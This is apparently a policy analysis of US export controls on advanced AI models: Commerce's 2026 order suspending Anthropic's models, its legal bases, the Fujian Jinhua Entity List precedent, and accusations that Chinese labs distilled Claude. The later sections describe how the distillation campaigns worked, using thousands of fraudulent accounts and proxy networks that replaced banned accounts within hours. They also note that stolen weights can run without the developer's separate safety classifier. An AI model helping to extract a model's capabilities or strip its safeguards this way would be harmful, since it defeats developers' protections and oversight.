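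Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce alone could therefore decide that Anthropic needed a licence to let, for example, a Canadian engineer use Fable 5, even though several departments could have had a say in whether to grant it.

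Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards can still have flaws. But if the account is accurate, the department's own experts thought the safeguards in place when Lutnick ordered the shutdown were strong. Commerce could settle the question by publishing the evaluation it relied on.

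### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence. Each provision has a weakness that the other partly offsets. He did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights.

Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The statute gives informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control, so Commerce can properly impose one by letter. The power is also not limited to a few hostile countries, which makes it the better legal basis for a worldwide order. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

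But Congress attached this power to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what entitled him to skip it. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces their letter, which contains twelve questions. Kessler later answered that is-informed letters need no interagency review, which explains how BIS handles such letters in general but not how Fable 5 became an identified emerging technology. Commerce could argue that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for public comment. That argument is persuasive as a practical matter, but to accept it a court would have to disregard the statute's identification requirement.

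Section 744.22, the catch-all control on military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries, has no such step. Paragraph (b) covers exporters who do not know that an item is intended for military intelligence use. BIS may notify them of an "unacceptable risk" of that use, and they then need a licence for the transactions BIS specifies.

Commerce had some evidence for a risk of this kind. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown that is otherwise sceptical of the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding a factual basis. Diversion can also begin in a friendly country. According to Semafor, American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry could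 justify requiring a licence for the South Korean company, or perhaps for every foreign company.

The same finding is much harder to extend to every foreign citizen on earth. A Canadian programmer living in California is a "foreign person", and so is a French schoolteacher who wants help with a lesson plan. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled or how these people would further them. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, also calls the choice of provision odd. The choice would be less odd if Lutnick meant to rely on section 744.22 for the risk and section 4817 for the worldwide reach. But the order would then depend on both provisions, and the identification problem would return.

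Both provisions also apply only if the models are items that Commerce controls. Weights fit easily into that category, but Lutnick named the models themselves, which Commerce had never before treated as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using some other item, and the EAR's definition says "required" instead. Lutnick did not say what the other item was, though hacking software may have been a reasonable answer.

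### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The most important legal question is whether anything was exported. Suppose a user in Paris asks Fable 5 to find the bug in a program. The weights stay on Anthropic's server, the user never sees the model's code or design, and only text about the bug leaves the country.

To restrict access by a foreigner inside the United States, the government must rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code. Under BIS's definition, inspecting an item is a release only if it reveals the technology in the item. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling an exchange of prompts and answers a release of the model stretches the term considerably.

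BIS had also given companies the opposite advice for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. Even under the AI Diffusion Rule, foreign customers could send requests to a hosted model. An agency may change its reading of its own rules, and an advisory opinion addresses particular facts, but an agency that reverses fifteen years of guidance would usually be expected to explain why. Lutnick made this reversal in a private letter to one company.

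The government has better arguments than this history suggests. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the broadest one, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and an advanced AI model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good account of why Congress might want BIS to have the power, but it does not identify which transaction is the export.

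Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text of the letter was public and thought the government's authority at least plausible, makes more progress by separating the weights from the model's answers and from access to the running model. The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who handle the file and would not affect ordinary customers. Individual answers are a more promising basis for restricting customers. If a user abroad receives instructions needed to develop a controlled item, such as certain software for cyberattacks, then information of a controlled kind has crossed the border, whether or not the model has.

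That argument covers the dangerous answers but not harmless ones like the French lesson plan. To justify banning all access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the two, so only a total ban would block the dangerous ones. The legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. BIS's 2016 statement is also an obstacle, because an answer the model has not yet written is only potential access. The theory would have suited a narrower order than Lutnick's, such as a licence requirement for answers containing working exploit code.

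Commerce might also point to distillation, which lets a foreign developer with only a customer's access copy some of what makes a model valuable. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, the form that a machine runs, though the work is laborious and the results are imperfect. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If giving someone the whole program does not release its source code, using the program to answer their questions can hardly do so. The comparison seems right for ordinary users but weaker for a customer who sends millions of carefully chosen questions. However, a rule about that customer would be very different from the June order.

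Both sides of this argument draw on the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*, 2026). It went to the Senate the next day and had not advanced by June, when its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, proposed adding its text to the annual defence bill. Critics of the order ask why Congress would grant BIS a power it already had. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, wrote in June that bad actors could train models on controlled American chips over a network and that BIS "has no authority to require a license".

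A pending bill is weak evidence of what an existing law means, because legislators often vote to settle a doubt. The companion bill's sponsors said only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office. Supporters were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies renting chips, and hardly at all of people using chatbots. Still, Lawler's definition is broad enough to cover even negligent access by a foreign person, over a network, to any item under US jurisdiction. That could include a hosted model, if a model counts as an item. The bill would thus give the government much of what it claimed in June, although the House version would also require Commerce to brief Congress on the risk, method and economic effect of any planned regulation.

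Under the law as it stood in June, the order had a strong legal basis for forbidding Anthropic to send the weights abroad. It had a reasonable basis for covering foreign staff who could open the file, subject to the long-standing uncertainty about whether weights count as object code. The critics have the stronger case about customers who only used the service, and the order's application to those customers was the reason the models were shut down.

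### The lawsuit, Congress and the voluntary framework

Anthropic called the order disproportionate, but obeyed it and negotiated rather than challenge it in court. The company had just filed confidentially for an initial public offering. It was also already suing the government because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some observers saw the export order as a continuation of that dispute. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", and called it "simply cartoonish", as quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

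Instead, the suit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. It filed in the federal court in Washington on June 23, asked the judge to set the order aside, and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. It probably had to rely on that claim because ECRA exempts export control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion also argued that the models' output was protected "informational material". Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before the court had ruled, so the order's legality remained undecided.

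That helps the government, because Commerce can use the same theory again. The next developer to receive a letter will face the same choice between obeying at once and risking prosecution while a court considers the order. An order that lasts only a few weeks will usually end before a judge reaches the merits.

Members of Congress focused on the lack of standards. The four who wrote on June 18 asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had judged them all by the same test, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade officials to lift the order. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies more closely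 before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

He pointed the committee to an executive order that President Trump had signed on June 2, ten days before the letter. The order directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to an advanced model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. It also set an August deadline for agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities. OpenAI did something similar to the voluntary framework in late June, when it released GPT-5.6 first to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. It said at the time that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

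Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June letter therefore also serves as a threat, which can work even if its legal theory is doubtful, since few companies will want to be the one that tests it. Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items not yet on the control list, so that all developers could see what worried the government.

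### Why the order would not have stopped a thief

The shutdown was quick because the Commerce Secretary could write to Anthropic, which had its offices and executives in the United States. Anthropic controlled access to every running copy and could turn the models off without anyone else's help. It would not have that control over a stolen copy of the weights, and a letter to Anthropic would not make the thief turn that copy off.

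If intruders had copied the weights of Mythos 5 on June 11, the next day's order would have disabled the model for the British testers and for the Glasswing partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in their own software, but the thieves would still have had their copy. The new classifier would not have stopped them either, because Anthropic runs it as a separate system alongside the model, and anyone who takes the weights can leave it out. After a theft, an order like the one in June could therefore make things worse by taking the best defensive tool from people who were about to need it. It could also bar foreign employees from the model while Anthropic was trying to understand what the thieves could do with it, a danger that Rozenshtein raised even about the jailbreak.

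A letter sent before the theft is more useful, but only to a limited extent, because the June licence requirement applied to Anthropic by name. A hacker who downloaded the weights on June 20 could have argued that nobody had informed him of the requirement. BIS could have responded by citing its rule on stolen passwords, since Anthropic needed a licence to send him the file that day. No court has decided between these positions. BIS's argument could have worked only for thefts during the eighteen days between the first letter and the last. A theft on June 11 or July 2 would have fallen under the general rules for unlisted items.

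BIS could write a much narrower letter than Lutnick's that would be useful against theft. It would cover only the weights, stay in force for as long as the model was dangerous, and exempt the developer's foreign staff, as Lutnick did on June 26. Such a letter would not affect customers, and it would avoid the dispute over remote access, because sending a copy of the weights abroad is an export under any reading of the rules. It would still face the identification problem under section 4817 and the problem of applying a military-intelligence provision to the whole world, though BIS could reduce the second problem by naming the countries it was worried about.

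Once weights have been stolen, BIS would do better to write to the companies that the thief needs. A letter could require a chip distributor to get a licence before selling to a named customer, which is how Commerce used these letters for years before it sent one to Anthropic. Shipping a chip is plainly an export, but BIS took the view in its cloud opinions that renting someone a server is not. A letter to a cloud provider would therefore meet the objection that Legion raised, unless some other rule covers rented computing. In both cases BIS has to know whom to name, and each letter binds only the company that receives it, so the thief can try another supplier.

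## The Entity List and Fujian Jinhua after the theft of chip designs

The Entity List avoids the main limit of an is-informed letter because it names the buyer, and so binds every supplier of items subject to the EAR, in any country. In October 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker accused of using designs stolen from the American company Micron. This is the closest precedent for listing a company that holds stolen weights. The listing halted Jinhua's new factory within days, but mainly because a chip factory depends on its suppliers in ways that a copied model does not.

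### How a company gets onto the list

BIS started the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and has since widened it a good deal. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) added grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets the government list a party only if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials don't have to prove a crime, or even show that the party has done anything yet. The section gives five examples of qualifying conduct: supporting terrorists, strengthening the armed forces of states that sponsor terrorism, certain dealings in conventional weapons, obstructing BIS's checks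 on how buyers use American goods, and conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR. Stealing technology is not among them, but the examples are only illustrative, and BIS could easily list a company that had taken a dangerous model under the general standard. BIS cannot use the section to list a US person.

The interagency End-User Review Committee decides whether to add a company to the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. Adding a company requires a majority vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the President.

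After the vote, BIS publishes the entry in the Federal Register. It does not have to propose the listing first, invite comments or delay its effect. The 32 additions in BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on September 12, 2025, four days before their scheduled publication date. Goods already on their way to a newly listed company could still be delivered if they arrived by October 14. The reasons for the listings include diverting electronics to Russia, supplying the Chinese military and buying chipmaking machines for companies already on the list, but not stealing technology.

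Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. The strictest common terms require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and apply a presumption of denial. Licence exceptions are almost never available.

Under the same section, BIS can give suppliers an is-informed notice about a party that meets the listing standard before that party appears on the list. Officials can give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. They can issue similar notices about a party they suspect of being a front for a listed company.

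If the government doesn't know the culprit's name, BIS can still list an address that presents a high risk of diversion, and the restrictions then apply to every company that uses it. This works for a warehouse that receives smuggled chips, but it would help against hackers only if investigators had traced them to a physical location where they also took deliveries.

### How a company gets off it

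Removing a company from the list is harder than adding one, because the committee must agree unanimously to remove it. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list unless another department appeals to a higher body and wins.

A listed company applies for removal in writing to the committee's chair. The members have the same 30 days to vote, and if they refuse, the company cannot use the appeals procedure in the regulations. The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so in principle it can remove an entry without an application.

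BIS may remove a company from the Entity List if the company has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. Under the regulations, an acquittal is not a ground for removal, although a company could offer one as evidence.

The process can move quickly when the government wants it to, though Fujian Jinhua's experience has been very different. In November 2025, Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* reported that a Chinese entity had been removed from the list and that the electronics distributor Arrow had won BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action.

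### Micron's designs and the factory in Jinjiang

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company, was founded to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated the market. China had almost no experience in making these chips, so Jinhua looked for a partner that could develop the manufacturing process. Huxiu's *长鑫“同辈”，福建晋华的命运令人唏嘘* (2026), a Chinese commentary sympathetic to the company, gives the fullest account of what followed.

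In May 2016 Jinhua signed an agreement with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker. Jinhua would pay for the factory and the special equipment, UMC would develop the process, and the two would share the results. Construction began in the city of Jinjiang that July. The first phase was to cost about 37 billion yuan, and the plan was to start production in 2018 and make 60,000 wafers a month. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.)

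Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in Taiwan and the United States in 2017, alleging that UMC had obtained Micron's memory-chip technology through employees of Micron's Taiwanese operation and passed it to Jinhua. The two companies sued Micron in China for patent infringement, and in July 2018 a Chinese court ordered Micron's local subsidiaries to stop selling some of their products. The dispute was still commercial at that point, and Micron was arguably losing the Chinese part of it.

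A Commerce official signed Jinhua's addition to the Entity List on October 25, 2018. The department announced it on October 29, and it took effect the next day. BIS's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) imposed a licence requirement for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no exceptions. Days later, the Justice Department announced criminal charges against Jinhua and UMC.

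The government listed Fujian Jinhua at least ten months after the alleged theft, which Micron's lawsuits date to 2017 at the latest. If the designs changed hands around the time of the agreement with UMC, the delay was about 29 months. Procedure took up little of that time, since the listing took effect five days after the official signed it.

### Why Commerce did not need to prove the theft

The listing rule finds that Jinhua "poses a significant risk of becoming involved" in activities that could harm national security. This is a prediction, and the rule does not mention theft. The Department of Commerce's press release, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018), explains the reasoning. Jinhua was close to finishing a large amount of DRAM capacity, with "likely U.S.-origin technology", and the extra output threatened the long-term survival of American companies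 that supplied the same components for military systems. *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (Lawder, 2018) reported that the administration feared cheap Chinese chips would flood the market and put those suppliers out of business.

Commerce came closest to alleging theft in the phrase about US-origin technology, which it qualified with "likely." This careful wording allowed the committee to act while the theft was in dispute, and a later finding that nobody had stolen anything would not directly contradict its reasons.

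The drafting also makes the precedent more useful for stolen weights. Investigators may take months to work out how a model reached a foreign company, and may never be able to reveal how they know. Under the Jinhua approach, the committee would need only specific facts suggesting that the company has a dangerous model and may use it against American interests. It could leave prosecutors to determine who broke into the server.

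Commerce's theory of harm was economic and concerned an entire industry's output. The weakness of this approach is that it would apply to almost any well-funded foreign competitor of an American military supplier, including one that had developed all its technology itself. If Commerce's real concern was the theft, it left that out of its published reasons, and Jinhua had no formal finding of theft to contest.

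### The day the engineers left

According to Huxiu, all the staff whom American equipment companies had stationed at Jinhua's factory left on the first day of the restrictions. They stopped installing machines and helping to prepare for production, and their employers withheld equipment that Jinhua had ordered. Lam Research and Applied Materials, two of the main American makers of chipmaking machines, ended technical support and stopped answering calls and emails. Jinhua also lost contact that day with IBM, which had sold it the software that coordinates work on the factory floor.

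Two days later UMC suspended the partnership, although BIS had not listed UMC. UMC was developing the manufacturing process, so the suspension left Jinhua without the people who were supposed to make the designs work.

A memory chip design is of little use without the ability to manufacture it. The factory needs machines from a small number of suppliers and people who can install them, adjust them to work together and keep repairing them. Raising the share of working chips on each wafer also takes a lot of trial and error. Jinhua had the building, much of the equipment and, if Micron was right, the designs. It still needed ongoing help from companies that could not risk defying BIS, and the listing cut off all of that help at once.

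BIS was also fortunate with the timing. An immediate response in 2016 would have interrupted the project earlier, but Jinhua had to build a factory before it could use the designs, so the listing 29 months later was still in time, just before mass production.

Huxiu reports that the standstill at Jinhua lasted nearly six years. It also reports that by August 2026 the factory was making a steady 40,000 wafers a month and planned to reach 60,000 during the year, which was the original target for 2018. Without the interruption, Jinhua might have grown as CXMT did, another Chinese DRAM company that started in 2016. CXMT licensed and bought patents, stayed off the Entity List, and had become a publicly traded rival to the three largest DRAM makers by the time Jinhua recovered. The comparison is imperfect because CXMT also made different technical choices and began production when Chinese equipment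 suppliers were stronger.

### Acquitted, and still on the list

UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to trade-secret theft, paid $60 million and helped prosecutors with their case against Jinhua, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. UMC settled with Micron the following year. Jinhua and Micron settled at the end of 2023 and dropped their lawsuits against each other worldwide.

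The criminal case against Jinhua continued without Micron's civil claims. On February 27, 2024, after a non-jury trial, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco found the company not guilty (Reuters, *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*, 2024). Prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. The verdict came almost five years and four months after the listing.

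Jinhua stayed on the list, and BIS tightened its entry nine months later. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) names Jinhua among 16 companies that received a new designation, Footnote 5, in December 2024. The original listing covered items already subject to the EAR. Footnote 5 adds a foreign direct product rule, so suppliers in many other countries also need a licence to send the company certain chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. BIS presumably saw foreign-made machines as a gap in the restrictions on these companies.

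The committee can modify an entry only by a unanimous vote, so unless the matter went to a higher body, no department objected to tighter restrictions on a company that a federal judge had just acquitted. There is no sign that BIS has removed or relaxed the entry since.

Jinhua's acquittal is legally consistent with its listing. The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but the committee needs only reasonable cause to list a company. The committee had also based the listing on the threat it saw to American suppliers from Jinhua's production capacity, which the trial did not concern.

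The listing is much harder to defend as fair treatment. Jinhua had no hearing before it was listed, and its later trial could not lift the restrictions. UMC admitted a crime, paid a fine and carried on trading, while Jinhua won its case but lost most of a decade. One can reply that UMC cooperated and that Jinhua would have profited from the designs. That explains why the government wanted to stop Jinhua's factory in 2018, but not why a company should have so little chance to contest the decision afterwards.

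The case also shows why officials would be reluctant to wait for a court. BIS can list a company quickly because listing requires so little proof. If BIS had needed a conviction before it could list Jinhua, the factory would have had more than five years to produce chips, and BIS would still have had no conviction at the end.

With stolen weights, the risk of a mistake would probably be greater. Hackers route attacks through other people's computers and can imitate one another's methods, and a company may possess a stolen file without knowing where it came from. A committee acting in the first week could easily name the wrong company. The need for speed would justify listing a company on incomplete evidence, but there is a strong case for following the listing with an early review at which the company could answer the accusation. The present rules leave such a review to the committee's discretion.

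### A factory needs suppliers, a file does not

Model weights are a finished product, so whoever copies them does not have to build a factory, tune a production process or recruit the developer's engineers. The thief can run the model as soon as it is loaded onto suitable machines, and can keep running it without the developer's support. A thief added to the Entity List 29 months after the theft could have used the model throughout that time.

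The holder of a stolen model still needs computers to run it. A listing can make it harder to buy chips or rent servers, and the remote computing rule that Morrison Foerster describes may close off some of those rentals. But a listing cannot switch off chips that the holder already owns. A data centre's own staff can keep its servers running for years, whereas chipmaking machines need frequent attention from specialists. A listing would therefore hurt a start-up with no hardware far more than a large technology company with full data centres.

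The two kinds of harm also require different scales of operation. Jinhua could threaten Micron's business only by producing chips in enormous quantities, so stopping mass production removed the danger. A group that wants a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon does not need to serve millions of customers, so restrictions that prevent it from launching a commercial service might not stop the most dangerous uses.

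A listing would do little to stop further copying of the weights. Its licence requirement applies when the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. If the listed company gives the weights to an unlisted one, the listing does not forbid the transfer, although other parts of the EAR might. The listing also does not require the company to delete anything, and Jinhua kept whatever designs it had.

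A thief of model weights can also evade a listing more easily than Jinhua could, because copying a file to a new subsidiary takes minutes, while moving a factory to a new company is slow and hard to hide. BIS recognised the general problem in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary escaped the restrictions unless BIS listed it as well, and BIS complained that it kept having to publish new rules to catch up with new companies. The government suspended the change within weeks, after trade talks with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. For now, a listed thief can set up a separate company to rent servers, and BIS has to find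 that company and either list it or notify its suppliers.

In one respect, delay is more effective against a stolen model than against a stolen chip design. A leading model can fall behind its successors within a year, so even a few months' difficulty in obtaining computers could deprive a commercial thief of much of its expected gain. Jinhua's designs were still worth pursuing after a six-year interruption. But the listing would have to come early to have this effect. TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in June 2026 more than 100 Chinese companies that officials had lined up for listing, including DeepSeek and CXMT, had still not been listed.

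## DeepSeek, Megaspeed and the time a listing takes

Fujian Jinhua's listing took effect five days after an official signed it. Commerce has been much slower with companies accused of taking American AI capabilities or chips, and the law explains very little of the delay. A government committee reportedly approved DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, for the Entity List in 2025, but Commerce did not publish the entry. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, went onto the list in November 2026, at least about two years after Commerce began investigating it.

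### Copying a model by questioning it

American developers accuse DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, rather than of stealing weights. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as an established and often legitimate technique, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" at less cost than training from scratch. The dispute is about companies that use false accounts to distill a competitor's model, in violation of the competitor's terms.

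The distiller sends the teacher many questions, records the answers and trains the student to give similar ones. The distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, and train the student to earn better grades. The teacher's weights stay on the developer's server throughout.

Someone who steals weights gets the whole model at once and needs computers only to run it. A distiller also needs enough computing power to train the student model, and gets an imitation that is strongest in the abilities the distiller asked about. Outsiders can't easily measure how much a given distillation campaign adds. The victim is more likely to notice distillation than theft, because every question passes through its machines, and it can interrupt the copying by closing accounts.

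The student model may still be dangerous. Research cited by Just Security suggests that a distilled model can keep much of the teacher's ability but lose some of its safety training. If the distiller publishes the weights, anyone can download them.

Export law is harder to apply to a distilled model than to a stolen one. Stolen American weights remain subject to the EAR in any country, but a distilled model trained abroad is a new foreign product that contains none of those weights. BIS has repealed the 2025 provision that could have covered such a model if the distiller had used American-designed chips. Under BIS's old opinions on cloud services, the answers used to train it were probably not exports either. BIS therefore has to act against the company, which it can do through the Entity List without first showing that anyone exported anything.

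### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for an account to pass as an ordinary busy customer. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on programming and tool use. Moonshot also targeted tool use, along with the reasoning needed for long tasks. DeepSeek ran a smaller campaign aimed at reasoning and used Claude to grade answers.

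The laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which ran networks of fake accounts and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had hidden their requests behind third-party services. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. All three companies compete with the laboratories they complain about, and most of the evidence is in their own logs. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI describe much the same conduct by DeepSeek, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies in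 a joint advisory, a warning that does not oblige any supplier to stop selling.

Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment in June, when it tried outside business hours. Just Security acknowledges an obvious defense of the company, which is that American laboratories trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. This weakens the complaint that distillation is unfair. It does less to weaken the security argument, since a distilled model's usefulness to the Chinese military does not depend on how the American laboratory obtained its training data.

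A Just Security essay argues that BIS should list all three laboratories on the terms it imposed on Jinhua. The evidence Anthropic describes would probably satisfy the "reasonable cause" standard. The essay cites as precedent the January 2025 listing of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, but BIS gave a military reason for that listing, so it does not establish that distillation alone is enough.

In January 2026 the administration stopped presuming denial for sales of certain advanced chips to Chinese commercial buyers and began reviewing them case by case. Listing a laboratory would restore the presumption of denial for that laboratory and extend it to ordinary software and parts. But the laboratory could still rent American computing power through intermediaries, or physically carry its training data to a data centre in Southeast Asia. Just Security therefore treats a listing as the first of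 three stages. In the second, the President would use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from supplying training capacity to the laboratories. The third would freeze the laboratories' assets.

### The approvals that Commerce did not publish

The committee had already approved DeepSeek for listing when Anthropic made its accusation. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported on June 16, 2026 that the approval came in 2025, as did those of Jinhua's rival CXMT and other companies. More than 100 companies were waiting for Commerce to publish their entries. The report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said that at least 75 Chinese entities on the waiting list worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others on the list had supplied Russian drones that turned up in Poland.

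Given the dates, the committee can't have relied on Anthropic's figures. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and those were more likely the committee's concerns. Publishing the DeepSeek entry might therefore not show whether BIS regards distillation as grounds for listing.

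Until BIS files the entry, the committee's vote does not bind any supplier. An American distributor can keep selling unlisted electronics to a company that the committee considers a security risk, and may not know that the committee discussed it. For this reason, one of Reuters' sources thought it was more urgent to publish the entries for obscure companies. Any supplier that reads the news already knows to be careful with DeepSeek, but has no such warning about a small parts dealer.

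The waiting list built up during an unusually long pause in additions. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and June 26, 2026, when the data end. The last round before the pause, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), added 29 entries effective October 8: 19 in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates.

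The pause ended with the Megaspeed rule of November 23. *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, checked the titles of BIS's 2026 rules and found only two earlier ones about the Entity List, both from August. One removed a Turkish company and the other removed two addresses of a Hong Kong company. The Megaspeed rule therefore contained the first additions since October 2025, 411 days after the previous round. At its old pace, BIS would have made eleven rounds of additions in that time.

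None of the seven companies in the Megaspeed rule is an AI laboratory, so as of November 25, BIS had not listed any of the six companies in the September advisory since the agencies named them. However, one of the seven is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

### The case for holding back

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. Presidents Trump and Xi had reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. Koren and Spicher write that Commerce then paused export control actions affecting China.

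China can do real damage in return because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that American weapons, cars and chip factories need. Just Security, which wants the laboratories listed, accepts that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate the heavy rare earths and little in reserve. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that in June China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ministry linked the ban to Washington's addition of Chinese companies to a different list, of firms tied to the Chinese military.

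That episode supports Kessler's fear, but it also suggests that restraint at Commerce achieves little if another department keeps listing Chinese companies. China retaliated even though BIS had held back for eight months.

The critics reply that a list is useful only if it keeps growing. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared it to an arcade game in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles". Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said that trade policy was "overshadowing" a national security tool. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS amended the entry each time. Suppliers who check buyers against a frozen list would not recognise the next name. Enforcement also depends on the list.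 Six of the seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 arose from Entity List violations.

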